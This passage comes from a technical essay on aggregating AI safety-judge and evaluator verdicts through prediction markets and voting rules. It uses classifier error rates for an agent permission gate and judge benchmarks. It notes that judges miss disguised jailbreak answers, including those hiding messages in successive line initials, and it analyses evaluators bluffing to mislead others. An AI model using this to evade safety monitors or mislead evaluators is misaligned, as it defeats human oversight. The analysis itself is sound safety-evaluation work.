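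The price of 0.52 is still a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, which is 0.72. The price is an average of the evaluators' beliefs, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest, whereas independent pieces of evidence that agree should make the group more confident than any member. If all five evaluators had received a signal that the answer was correct, the price would be only 0.68 and the probability 0.986. An organiser can use this market to reach a verdict but shouldn't report its price as the probability that the answer is correct.

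### A tax that produces log-odds weights

Linear weights give very reliable evaluators too little influence. In the second example, the evaluator with competence 0.8 has a weight of 0.6, and the three opposing weights of 0.2 also sum to 0.6, so the Kelly price is exactly 0.50 and the market gives no answer. The log-odds rule selects the strong evaluator's answer, which is right with probability 0.54 given these votes.

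To move the market towards the log-odds rule, Airiau and colleagues tax winnings. A successful stake of s on "yes" normally earns a profit of s(1 − p)/p. After the tax, the profit is

((1 − p)/p) × (1 − e^(−ks))/k.

The parameter k sets the severity of the tax. When k is close to zero, the trader keeps nearly everything. When k is large, profits level off quickly, and no stake, however big, can earn more than (1 − p)/(pk). A losing trader still loses its whole stake. (One formula in the paper applies the tax to the returned stake as well, but the proof taxes only the profit.)

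Consider a trader that has already staked s on "yes" and could add a little more. If the answer is "yes", each extra unit of stake brings ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−ks) after tax. If the answer is "no", the trader loses the extra unit. With a large k, all stakes and profits are small compared with the trader's money, and over such a small range the logarithm is almost a straight line. The trader therefore weighs the average gain against the average loss, as a risk-neutral one would, and stops adding when they are equal:

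b × ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−ks) = 1 − b.

Taking logarithms gives

s = (1/k) × [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(p/(1 − p))].

At a price of one half, the second logarithm is zero, so an evaluator with competence q stakes ln(q/(1 − q))/k. This is its log-odds weight divided by k, which is the same for every evaluator. So as k grows, the market's answer becomes the same as the log-odds rule's.

### An error in the price formula

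Airiau and colleagues derive this theorem from a lemma about the equilibrium price, but the lemma is wrong. It implies that, for large k, the log-odds of the price equal the average log-odds of the beliefs. For the panel of five, the log-odds sum to 0.94 and average 0.19, which corresponds to a price of 0.547.

The bets don't balance at that price. The stakes in the formula are amounts of money, while the balancing condition compares numbers of securities, so we have to divide the "yes" stakes by p and the "no" stakes by 1 − p. The proof of the lemma drops these divisors. With them, the condition for large k is

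(1/p) × Σ [ln(bᵢ/(1 − bᵢ)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] over the "yes" side = (1/(1 − p)) × Σ [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(bᵢ/(1 − bᵢ))] over the "no" side.

For the panel of five, the price that solves the equation is about 0.533. The theorem still holds because it concerns only whether the price is above or below one half. At a price of one half, the two divisors are equal and cancel, so the traders want more "yes" than "no" securities exactly when the log-odds of their beliefs have a positive sum.

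The error matters to an organiser who wants a probability as well as a verdict. If the lemma were right, multiplying the log-odds of the price by the number of evaluators would give the correct probability of 0.72, but with the true price it gives 0.66.

### How much tax is needed

The theorem holds in the limit as k goes to infinity, where traders no longer have a reason to bet. The following figures assume Kelly traders and a price of one half.

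| k | Stake at competence 0.9 | Stake at competence 0.6 | Ratio of the stakes | Profit after tax at competence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4.00 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.137 | 4.92 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.103 | 5.34 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.034 | 5.57 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 5.44 | 0.009 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 5.42 | 0 |

Without the tax, a trader with competence 0.9 gains 0.64 units on average. At k = 100 it gains 0.006, so it has very little reason to examine an item carefully, or to trade at all. Giving traders more money at the start would not help, because a Kelly trader cares about proportional changes in its wealth.

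A particular panel may need only a mild tax, however. In the panel of five, the log-odds rule lets evaluator 1 decide every item. The market does the same once evaluator 1's stake at a price of one half exceeds the other four stakes combined. That stake is slightly too small at k = 1 (0.675 against 0.698) but large enough at k = 2 (0.552 against 0.529). For one evaluator with competence 0.99 and three with competence 0.7, k = 1 is enough and reduces the error rate from 3.3% to 1%. But an organiser who doesn't know the competences can't tell which k the panel needs.

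### Other attitudes to risk

Traders who are more cautious than Kelly traders produce log-odds weights without any tax. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study traders with constant risk aversion, whose utility from an amount of money x is −e^(−cx). The larger c is, the more cautious the trader. Such a trader buys

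(1/c) × [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

A trader with exponential utility buys a number of "yes" securities proportional to the difference between the log-odds of its belief and the log-odds of the price, and a negative number means that it sells them. In the taxed market, the amount of money staked follows the log-odds instead. When all traders are equally risk-averse, the log-odds of the price are exactly the average log-odds of their beliefs. The panel's price would be 0.547, and an organiser could recover the correct probability from it. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, proves that no other smooth, risk-averse utility function makes demand proportional to this difference in log-odds.

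These traders have no fixed budget, which is a weakness of the model. Pennock and Wellman acknowledge that a trader certain of the answer would want to buy without limit.

Breugem also gives a formula for traders with constant relative risk aversion, who always stake the same fraction of their wealth when faced with the same bet. A number γ measures their caution. It is 1 for Kelly traders, and risk-neutral traders correspond to the limit as γ falls to zero. At a price of one half, Breugem's formula implies that an evaluator with competence q and one unit of money stakes

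(R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = (q/(1 − q))^(1/γ).

| γ | Stake at competence 0.9 | Stake at competence 0.7 | Stake at competence 0.6 | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Simple majority |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.38 | Between simple majority and linear weights |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Linear weights |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.10 | Between linear and log-odds weights |
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.042 | 0.020 | Almost log-odds weights |

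All three voting rules thus belong to one family, and the traders' caution determines which one the market reproduces. As with the tax, the weights become optimal only as the stakes shrink towards zero. Changing the traders' caution can reverse the verdict even when the evaluators and their beliefs stay the same. In the four-member example, the price favours the three weaker evaluators' answer at γ = 0.5, is exactly one half at γ = 1, and favours the strong evaluator's answer at γ = 2.

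He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, prove that if all traders have the same wealth and the same utility function, logarithmic utility is the only kind for which the price equals the average belief whatever the beliefs are. If beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, traders who are less cautious than those with logarithmic utility push the price of the likelier answer below the average belief, and more cautious traders push it above. Some utility functions also allow several equilibrium prices. With a quadratic utility function, for example, two traders with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 can balance their bets at 0.235, 0.5 or 0.764. There is only one equilibrium price if traders become less cautious, in absolute terms, as they get richer, as Kelly traders do.

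In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reach the more reassuring conclusion that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. That is good enough for a rough forecast, but even a small deviation can matter for a verdict, because the panel's price of 0.52 is only 0.02 away from the opposite answer.

### Unequal money and outside interests

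Airiau and colleagues give every trader the same amount of money and the same utility function. If Kelly traders have different amounts, He and Treich show that the price becomes

average belief + (covariance of belief and wealth)/(average wealth),

which is the average belief weighted by wealth. An evaluator's vote then counts in proportion to its money multiplied by 2q − 1. If evaluator 2 had two units instead of one, the panel's price would fall from 0.52 to 0.483 and the verdict would change to "incorrect". Risk-neutral traders with unequal budgets likewise produce a majority of money instead of a majority of traders, as Manski points out.

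*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a similar weighted average for election markets and adds that the people who choose to trade can differ greatly from the population. On a panel, too, an evaluator that does not bet has no influence on the price.

Differences in caution have a similar effect. Pennock and Wellman interpret a trader's willingness to take risks as its "expert weight", but a bold trader need not be an expert. In an example from He and Treich, two traders have constant risk aversion and beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9. If both are right 90% of the time, their opinions should cancel out. But if one is three times as cautious as the other, the price is 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which trader is bolder.

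Traders may also gain or lose outside the market when a particular answer is true. Suppose each evaluator on the panel would receive an extra 0.1 units if the answer it is judging turned out to be correct, perhaps because its maker also built the system being tested. The evaluators would then insure themselves by betting against that outcome. By He and Treich's formula for Kelly traders, the price would be

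0.52/(1 + 0.1 × 0.48) = 0.496,

and the verdict would change. The evaluators in this example are honest about their beliefs and bet in their own interest, but their bets no longer reflect their beliefs alone.

### Each trader has to know its own competence

The operator of a Kelly market sees only stakes, which is why Airiau and colleagues write in their published abstract that markets could "in principle" carry out weighted votes without eliciting competences. The information about competence comes from the evaluators, each of which, in the model, bets using the exact value of its own q. If an evaluator's estimate of its q is wrong, the error affects the price.

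Suppose evaluator 5 has a competence of 0.6 but sincerely believes that it is right 99% of the time. This overconfidence harms the panel to a different degree in each of the three markets.

| Market | Panel accuracy when all know their competence | Panel accuracy when evaluator 5 is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral traders | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Kelly traders | 89.8% | 80.0% |
| Kelly traders with a very heavy tax | 90.0% | 60.0% |

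Overconfidence does no harm with risk-neutral traders, because they ignore degrees of confidence. In the Kelly market the damage is limited, because a linear weight can never exceed 1. With log-odds weights, evaluator 5 decides every item, as if it had exaggerated on purpose. If an organiser doubts that the evaluators know how reliable they are, the untaxed market is safer, since the tax adds only 0.2 percentage points when everyone is well informed. Whether AI models know their own reliability is an empirical question.

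Betting gives traders a reason not to exaggerate their competence on purpose, and Airiau and colleagues count this as an advantage over asking for competences. The strength of that reason depends on what the trader is trying to maximise. At a price of one half, an evaluator with competence 0.6 maximises its expected log wealth by staking 0.2 of its wealth, for an average gain of 0.04. If it stakes everything, its average gain is 0.2, five times as much, but it is ruined 40% of the time. A Kelly trader would never accept that risk. An AI model that maximises its average gain would, and a panel of such models would produce the same result as a simple majority vote. The organiser therefore has to make sure that the traders maximise expected log wealth.

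### Limitations of the model

Airiau and colleagues list four limitations of the model. It makes the jury theorem's assumptions, such as independent errors, and treats each evaluator as equally reliable whichever answer is true. It covers a single round of betting, although the main argument for Kelly betting concerns wealth over many rounds. Its traders ignore their own effect on the price, and they all have the same, highly simplified utility function.

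An evaluator can reasonably ignore its own effect on the price in a large market, but not on a panel of five. In the Kelly equilibrium, evaluator 1 supplies 43% of all the money staked, so it raises the price of the securities it buys. If each evaluator instead accounts for this effect and chooses its best stake given the others' stakes, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no evaluator can gain by changing only its own stake. Evaluator 1 now stakes about 0.25 instead of 0.79, the others cut their stakes too, and the price is about 0.517. The verdict is still "correct", but the theorems no longer guarantee a match with any weighted vote. There is a second Nash equilibrium in which nobody bets, because a lone bettor has no one to win money from.

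The list leaves out the assumption that traders don't learn from the price. Evaluator 3 believes that the answer is correct with probability 0.4. If it sees a price of 0.52, it might conclude that someone better informed disagrees, and raise its estimate. Manski shows that such revisions leave the price unchanged in a market of risk-neutral traders if nobody's belief crosses the price. With Kelly traders, the price stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. If only some traders move, they lose influence. An evaluator that moves halfway to the price has half its former weight in the average. This would improve the verdict if the less reliable evaluators deferred more to the price, and worsen it if the more reliable ones did.

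Some betting schemes don't rely on traders ignoring their own influence. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), each language model submits a forecast and a wager. Its payoff depends on how far its forecast's score beats a benchmark, which depends on the other models' choices but not its own. A model does best by reporting its true belief and wagering in proportion to the margin by which it expects to beat the benchmark, or nothing if it expects to fall short. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium for a panel of any size, and no model needs to know what the others believe.

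## Rare failures and unequal costs

The theorems about one-shot markets concern only whether the price is above or below one half. That is enough for a tester who will act on the more probable answer, but safety testers seldom decide that way. Few people would release a system that is safe with probability 0.6, even though it is more likely safe than not. Testers usually set their own standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies how to certify that a model's rate of unsafe responses is below a threshold chosen in advance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) scores models that screen user requests separately on how often they miss attacks and how often they let harmless requests through. An organiser who wants to be 95% sure that a system is safe needs the probability itself, and the market price can be a very poor estimate of it.

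### Unanimous evidence and an unchanged price

Suppose safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and nine evaluators with independent errors and a competence of 0.8 all receive the signal "safe". Each believes "safe" with probability 0.8, so the bets balance only at a price of 0.80, whether the traders are risk-neutral, Kelly traders or taxed Kelly traders. By Bayes' rule, however, each signal multiplies the odds of "safe" by four, so the odds are 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1, which is a probability of 0.999996.

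An organiser who requires a price of 0.95 would reject this system, and adding more evaluators of the same quality would not raise the price. Yet if three of them agree, that already justifies a probability of 98.5%.

No formula can recover the correct probability from only the Kelly price and the number of traders. Two evaluators with beliefs of 0.6 each produce a price of 0.60, and so do two with beliefs of 0.99 and 0.21. With an even prior, the correct probability is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second.

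### When failures are rare

An uneven prior can put the price on the wrong side of one half. Suppose 90% of systems are safe and five evaluators with a competence of 0.8 all receive the signal "unsafe". Each starts from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "safe" and divides them by four, which leaves 2.25 to 1, or a belief of 0.69. All five vote "safe", and the Kelly price of "safe" is 0.69. But five independent signals should each divide the odds by four. The correct odds are 9 to 1,024, so the probability that the system is safe is 0.9%.

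Averaging the beliefs fails because it sets one signal's worth of evidence against the base rate, however many evaluators there are. Adding up the log-odds of the beliefs, as the heavily taxed market in effect does, is no better. Each belief already contains the base rate, so the sum counts it five times and implies that the system is safe with probability 0.98. The correct sum removes the surplus copies. If π is the prior probability of "safe" and there are n evaluators,

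ln(odds of "safe") = Σ ln(bᵢ/(1 − bᵢ)) − (n − 1) ln(π/(1 − π)).

In the example, this is 4.05 − 8.79 = −4.73, which gives 0.9% again.

Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, build a general decision rule on this correction. Each member reports a probability. The organiser divides the prior odds out of each report, multiplies the results, and checks whether the product passes a threshold that depends on the prior and on what each decision would gain or lose. The organiser doesn't need to estimate anyone's ability, because the reported probabilities already reflect it. Ben-Yashar and Danziger also prove that a weighted vote can match this rule only if each member's probability takes at most two values. A member that is 99% sure about one item and 51% sure about another casts the same vote on both, but can bet differently on them. The equivalence between markets and voting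 leaves out this advantage of markets.

Voting also has trouble with base rates. When the base rate of safe systems is higher than every evaluator's competence, an evaluator that votes for the more probable answer always votes "safe". The panel in the example would be right 90% of the time but catch no unsafe systems. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) explain in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that a suitably weighted vote is optimal if members vote their own opinions, which here means reporting their signals. A simple majority of the signals would be right 94.2% of the time. Requiring four "unsafe" signals out of five before rejecting a system raises this to 96.8%, because it accounts for how rare unsafe systems are.

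### False alarms and misses

So far, each evaluator has been equally reliable whichever answer is true. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule without that assumption. Let dᵢ be the probability that evaluator i flags an unsafe item, and fᵢ the probability that it flags a safe one. Let ρ be the share of items that are unsafe. If errors are independent, the organiser should reject an item when

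Σ ln(dᵢ/fᵢ) over the "unsafe" votes − Σ ln((1 − fᵢ)/(1 − dᵢ)) over the "safe" votes > ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) + ln(cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

An evaluator now has one weight for its "unsafe" votes and another for its "safe" votes. If it makes both errors equally often, both weights equal the log-odds weight. The right-hand side is zero when the prior is even and both errors are equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule rejects anything with more than a 5% probability of being unsafe, so it accepts only what is at least 95% likely to be safe.

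The two weights can be very different. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks dangerous actions. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. We can calculate the strength of each verdict from these rates.

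| | False alarms | Misses | A "block" multiplies the odds of danger by | An "allow" divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 11 | 14 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 208 | 6 |

Averaged over the two kinds of error, the competences are 0.92 and 0.91, so the two would be almost the same evaluator in a model with a single q. The base rate still matters for the stronger verdict. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, an action that both stages blocked would have a 17% chance of being dangerous.

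Approval by a hurried human is much weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests, and 86.4% approved it. Even if such testers never blocked a harmless command, their approval would divide the odds that a command is dangerous by only 1.16.

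*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-alarm rates from 3% to 90%. Mistral-medium-3 had the highest rate, flagging 417 of 465 harmless conversations. All 48 conversations it judged safe were harmless, so its "safe" votes were excellent evidence. Its "unsafe" votes added almost no information, because 80% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe, compared with 78% of all conversations.

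AI judges can be too strict or too lenient. When *SARSteer* (2025) compared a safety judge with human labels on 500 responses, the judge had raised 43 false alarms and missed three unsafe responses. The false alarms were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest an alternative. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the opposite bias in judges of correctness, which accept most right answers but also many wrong ones. Standard voting did not correct this bias, and letting a minority veto an answer corrected only part of it.

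The best choice of evaluators also depends on whether each one leans toward judging items safe or unsafe. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) compares ways of adding two members to a group that decides by simple majority. Suppose safe and unsafe items are equally likely, and the group starts with one evaluator that is right 70% of the time on both. Adding two more like it gives an accuracy of 78.4%. Adding two that are right 90% of the time on unsafe items and 50% on safe ones gives 76.8%, although their average competence is the same. If one of those two is instead right 50% of the time on unsafe items and 90% on safe ones, accuracy rises to 80.0%.

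### Three safety judges

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, measured both kinds of error for seven safety judges. Four language models answered risky questions in Chinese, most of them disguised to get past safety training, and the judges labelled the answers. Other models produced the reference labels, and experts checked samples of them. On the answers to disguised questions, about 20% of which were unsafe, three of the judges performed as follows.

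| Judge | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Weight of an "unsafe" vote | Weight of a "safe" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 2.00 | 0.23 |

WildGuard flags few answers, so its vote counts the most when it flags one and the least when it doesn't. PolyGuard, another of the seven, flagged 69% of safe answers but only 43% of unsafe ones, so both its weights would be negative.

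Suppose the three judges err independently, know their own error rates and the base rate, and trade in a Kelly market on whether an answer is unsafe.

| Judges that raise an alarm | Probability that the answer is unsafe | Kelly price of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.13 |
| One | 31–37% | 0.28–0.29 |
| Two | 82–86% | 0.44–0.45 |
| Three | 98.3% | 0.60 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the organiser should reject an answer when at least two of the three judges flag it, which would catch 41% of the unsafe answers. The market price passes one half only when all three flag it, so rejecting at that price would catch 7%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the organiser should reject any answer with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe, and one flag is enough to pass that threshold. Rejecting on one flag would catch 85% of the unsafe answers but also reject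 22% of the safe ones. Applying the 5% threshold to the market price would reject every answer, because the price never falls below 0.13.

The gap widens as failures get rarer. Two of the four models gave unsafe answers to only about 1% of the undisguised questions. If the judges' error rates stayed the same on those answers, an answer that raised three alarms would be unsafe with probability 70%, while the Kelly price of "unsafe" would be 0.06.

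None of the seven judges caught more than 27% of the unsafe answers that hid their message in the first characters of successive lines. Because the judges share this weakness, the true risk when no judge raises an alarm is probably higher than the 4.6% calculated by assuming independent errors.

### Repairing the market

Suppose the evaluators bet as if the prior were even, and the organiser brings in the base rate and the costs afterwards. In the example with five "unsafe" signals, each belief in "safe" becomes 0.2, so the price is also 0.20 and the verdict is right. But if the organiser multiplies the odds of that price by the prior odds, the odds become 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the verdict is wrong again. The organiser has to recover the total evidence before adding the prior. With traders of equal constant risk aversion, this means multiplying the log-odds of the price by the number of traders.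 Adding the log prior odds then gives 5 × (−1.39) + 2.20 = −4.73, and the verdict is right.

Individual Kelly stakes allow this, although Kelly prices don't. A trader that stakes s on "safe" at a price of p has a belief of p + s(1 − p), and one that stakes s on "unsafe" has a belief of p(1 − s). The organiser can work out every belief and add up the log-odds. The price then has no role, and the market is only a way of collecting probabilities.

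Alternatively, the organiser can join the market as one more trader. Its odds of "safe" should be the prior odds multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If everyone has the same constant risk aversion, the price of "safe" is then below one half exactly when the general rule would reject the item. A very heavily taxed market does the same. An untaxed Kelly market does not, because linear weights understate strong priors. If 1% of systems are unsafe, the two errors are equally costly, and two evaluators with a competence of 0.8 both signal "unsafe", the system is unsafe with probability 14%. But the average of the three beliefs in "safe", 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, is 0.46, so the market's answer would be "unsafe".

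These markets work with unequal error rates as long as each evaluator bets using both of its own rates. At an even prior, an evaluator that raises an alarm has log-odds of ln(d/f) for "unsafe", which is the weight the general rule requires. The Kelly stake also depends on the verdict, so at a price of one half, WildGuard would stake 0.76 of its bankroll after an alarm and 0.12 otherwise.

Getting traders to bet as if the prior were even is harder. An evaluator that assigns "safe" a probability of 0.69 expects to profit by buying at 0.20, whatever the organiser has asked it to assume. The organiser can instead refund, at random, eight out of nine bets on systems that turn out to be safe. Safe and unsafe systems are then equally common among the remaining bets, and refunded bets don't affect a trader's money, so betting as if the prior were even becomes the most profitable policy. However,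 this refunds 80% of all bets, or 98% if only 1% of systems are unsafe.

With all these repairs, the organiser doesn't have to measure competences but does need to know the base rate and how much worse one type of error is than the other. The base rate, which Berend and Kontorovich remark is easy to estimate from data, is harder to estimate when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 correctly labelled items are failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The difference in log-odds between those two rates is about as large as the weight of one vote from an evaluator with a competence of 0.8. The base rate also changes with how people use a system. In Yang and colleagues' test, the model Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of plain questions and 30% of disguised ones, a difference in log-odds larger than the weight of two such votes.

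Error rates also vary with the kind of item. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions in a sample of only 52, but 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the published one, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier. With a miss rate of 5.7%, an "allow" divides the odds of danger by 17, and with 17% it divides them by 6. An evaluator that relied on the lower figure when judging real actions would bet too much on "safe".

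## Markets in which evaluators trade in turn

In the one-shot markets, the evaluators all bet at once and learn nothing from the price. If they trade one after another, each can treat the current price as a summary of the evidence so far and add its own evidence. When every evaluator does this, the final price is the correct probability, and it falls on the same side of one half as the log-odds rule's verdict.

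### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The standard design for such a market comes from the economist Robin Hanson. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to how well a stated probability fits the outcome. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turns this into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast, provided that they pay the score of the old forecast and receive the score of the new one. In the logarithmic version, a trader that moves the price of "yes" from p to p′ receives

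b ln(p′/p) if the answer is "yes", and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is "no".

A negative amount is a loss. The organiser chooses the number b, which sets the size of the stakes.

A trader that gives "yes" a probability of r expects to receive

b [r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p′ to zero gives r/p′ = (1 − r)/(1 − p′), so p′ = r. A risk-neutral trader with a single turn therefore does best by moving the price to its own probability, r. By contrast, risk-neutral traders in the one-shot market staked everything they had and reproduced the simple majority.

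An automated market maker can run the same scheme by selling Arrow securities. If it has sold y "yes" securities and n "no" securities, its cost function is

C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a very small purchase of "yes" is

p = e^(y/b)/(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (y − n)/b.

Buying x "yes" securities thus raises the log-odds of the price by x/b, whatever the price was before.

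The organiser pays for the market but can lose only a limited amount. Each trader receives the score of its own forecast and pays the score of the forecast it replaces, so all the intermediate scores cancel. The organiser therefore loses b times the logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's final price to its opening price. If the market opens at 0.50, this is at most b ln 2, or 0.69b, however many traders take part.

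The subsidy also gives rational traders a reason to take part. Without it, risk-neutral traders with the same prior would refuse to bet against each other, because an offer to bet is a sign that the other side knows something (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, *Gaming Prediction Markets*, 2010). Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) lists Ford, Chevron and General Electric among the companies with internal markets of this kind.

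### Adding evidence to the price

Suppose the current price already reflects every earlier signal, and an evaluator with competence q receives a "yes" signal. If errors are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), so the evaluator should move the price until

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln(q/(1 − q)).

After a "yes" signal, an evaluator buys b ln(q/(1 − q)) "yes" securities, which is b times its log-odds weight. After a "no" signal, it buys the same number of "no" securities. When everyone has traded, the log-odds of the price equal the total weight of the "yes" votes minus that of the "no" votes. The price is then the full Bayesian posterior, and no tax is needed.

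In the panel of five, the price opens at 0.50. With b = 1, the trades are as follows.

| Evaluator | Securities bought | Price of "correct" afterwards | Payment if the answer is correct | Payment if it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 "correct" | 0.90 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 2 | 0.85 "incorrect" | 0.79 | −0.13 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 "incorrect" | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.41 "incorrect" | 0.63 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
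| 5 | 0.41 "correct" | 0.72 | 0.13 | −0.27 |

The final price of 0.72 is the correct probability, whereas the Kelly market's price was 0.52. The organiser loses 0.36 if the answer is correct and gains 0.58 if it is incorrect, so the average loss is 0.10. The evaluators would reach the same final price if they traded in a different order, but their individual payments would change.

This market also handles rare failures, because the organiser can open it at the base rate. In the earlier example, 90% of systems are safe and five evaluators with a competence of 0.8 all receive the signal "unsafe". The price of "safe" starts at 0.90 and falls with each trade to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12, 0.03 and finally 0.009, which is the correct probability that the system is safe. Each evaluator adds only its own evidence, so the base rate counts once. An evaluator whose error rate depends on whether the system is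 safe can use its separate weights for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. The organiser can compare the final price directly with whatever threshold the consequences of errors require.

An uneven opening price raises the worst-case loss. If the market opens at 0.99 for "safe" and the system turns out to be unsafe, the organiser can lose up to 4.6b. But if 99% of such systems are safe, the expected loss is at most 0.056b by Hanson's formula.

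Risk-averse traders don't move the price all the way to their beliefs. With b = 1, a Kelly trader with one unit of money and a belief of 0.9 would move the price from 0.50 to only about 0.73. With b = 0.01, the trader would move it almost to 0.90, because it would be risking only a tiny share of its wealth. As with the tax on winnings, the weights become right only as the stakes become small.

### Traders who ignore the price or copy it

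If each evaluator moves the price to the belief it formed from its own signal alone, the last evaluator alone determines the verdict. The panel's price would start at 0.50 and move to 0.90, then 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. The verdict would be "correct", but it would be "incorrect" if evaluator 4 traded last. Over many items with evaluator 5 trading last, the panel would be right only 60% of the time, as often as evaluator 5 alone.

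The scoring rule penalises this behaviour. Evaluator 2, with a belief of 0.3, would expect to gain 1.03b by moving the price from 0.90 to 0.30. But given both evaluators' signals, the answer is correct with probability 0.79, so the move loses 0.47b on average. Moving the price to 0.79 would earn 0.05b on average.

A single trader who ignores the current price can erase the evidence from all earlier trades. If evaluator 4 alone did this and moved the price to 0.40, evaluator 5 would assume that price reflected the earlier evidence and raise it to 0.50, leaving the panel with no verdict. An organiser who keeps a record of every trade could spot the jump, but later traders see only the current price.

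Evaluators can also err by copying the price. An evaluator that leaves the price unchanged neither earns nor loses anything, and the panel never learns its signal. Sometimes copying is the rational response to a badly designed procedure. *Steering the Herd* (2025) describes agents who act in turn and see only their predecessors' yes-or-no actions and how reliable each predecessor's signal was. Suppose all have a competence of 0.6 and the first two vote "yes". The third then finds "yes" more likely even if its own signal is "no", so it votes "yes" whatever its signal, and those who follow do the same. Economists call this an information cascade. In the scoring-rule market, a third evaluator with a "no" signal would lower the price from 0.69 to 0.60, and the next evaluator could infer that signal from the change.

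### When honest trading is an equilibrium

A trader with several turns might profit from misleading the others. It could push the price the wrong way, wait for another trader to rely on the false price, and then correct it. Chen and colleagues show that whether this is profitable depends on how the traders' signals are related.

The model has two risk-neutral traders, Alice and Bob. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. On her last turn, Alice has nothing to gain from deceit, so she moves the price to the probability that both signals together support. The final price is therefore the same whatever she did on her first turn, and so is the total that the two can expect to win. Because that total is fixed, Alice maximizes her own expected winnings by minimizing Bob's.

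If two traders' signals are independent given the truth, trading honestly lets the first trader limit what the second can earn. Both signals depend on the same truth, so revealing hers makes his easier to predict, and his then adds less information for him to profit from. Honest trading at the first opportunity is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one if every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs. Chen and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of traders and turns.

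Two evaluators, Alice and Bob, each with a competence of 0.8, illustrate the incentive. In a market that opens at 0.50, whoever trades first expects to earn 0.19b and the other 0.13b. If Alice has a "yes" signal but trades as if it were "no", and Bob believes her, then on average she loses 0.64b on the false trade and wins back only 0.56b by correcting the price later.

Evaluators earn more by trading early, and those who trade last can expect to earn little. After three evaluators with a competence of 0.8 have agreed, a fourth expects to earn only about 0.013b, so it has much less reason to examine the item carefully.

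Bluffing becomes profitable when the signals are independent and jointly determine the answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, and the question is whether both coins came up heads. The market opens at 0.25. If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is "no" and can earn 0.29b by pushing the price to zero. She could instead raise the price to 0.50, as if she had heads, at a loss of 0.41b. If Bob has heads, he then raises the price further, and she profits by pushing it to zero.

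Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a version in which Alice can only trade honestly or act as if she had heads. With fair coins, she plays the honest strategy two thirds of the time. Bob allows for a possible bluff, so he raises the price to only 0.75 when he has heads. When Alice has tails, she then earns 0.29b on average whether or not she bluffs.

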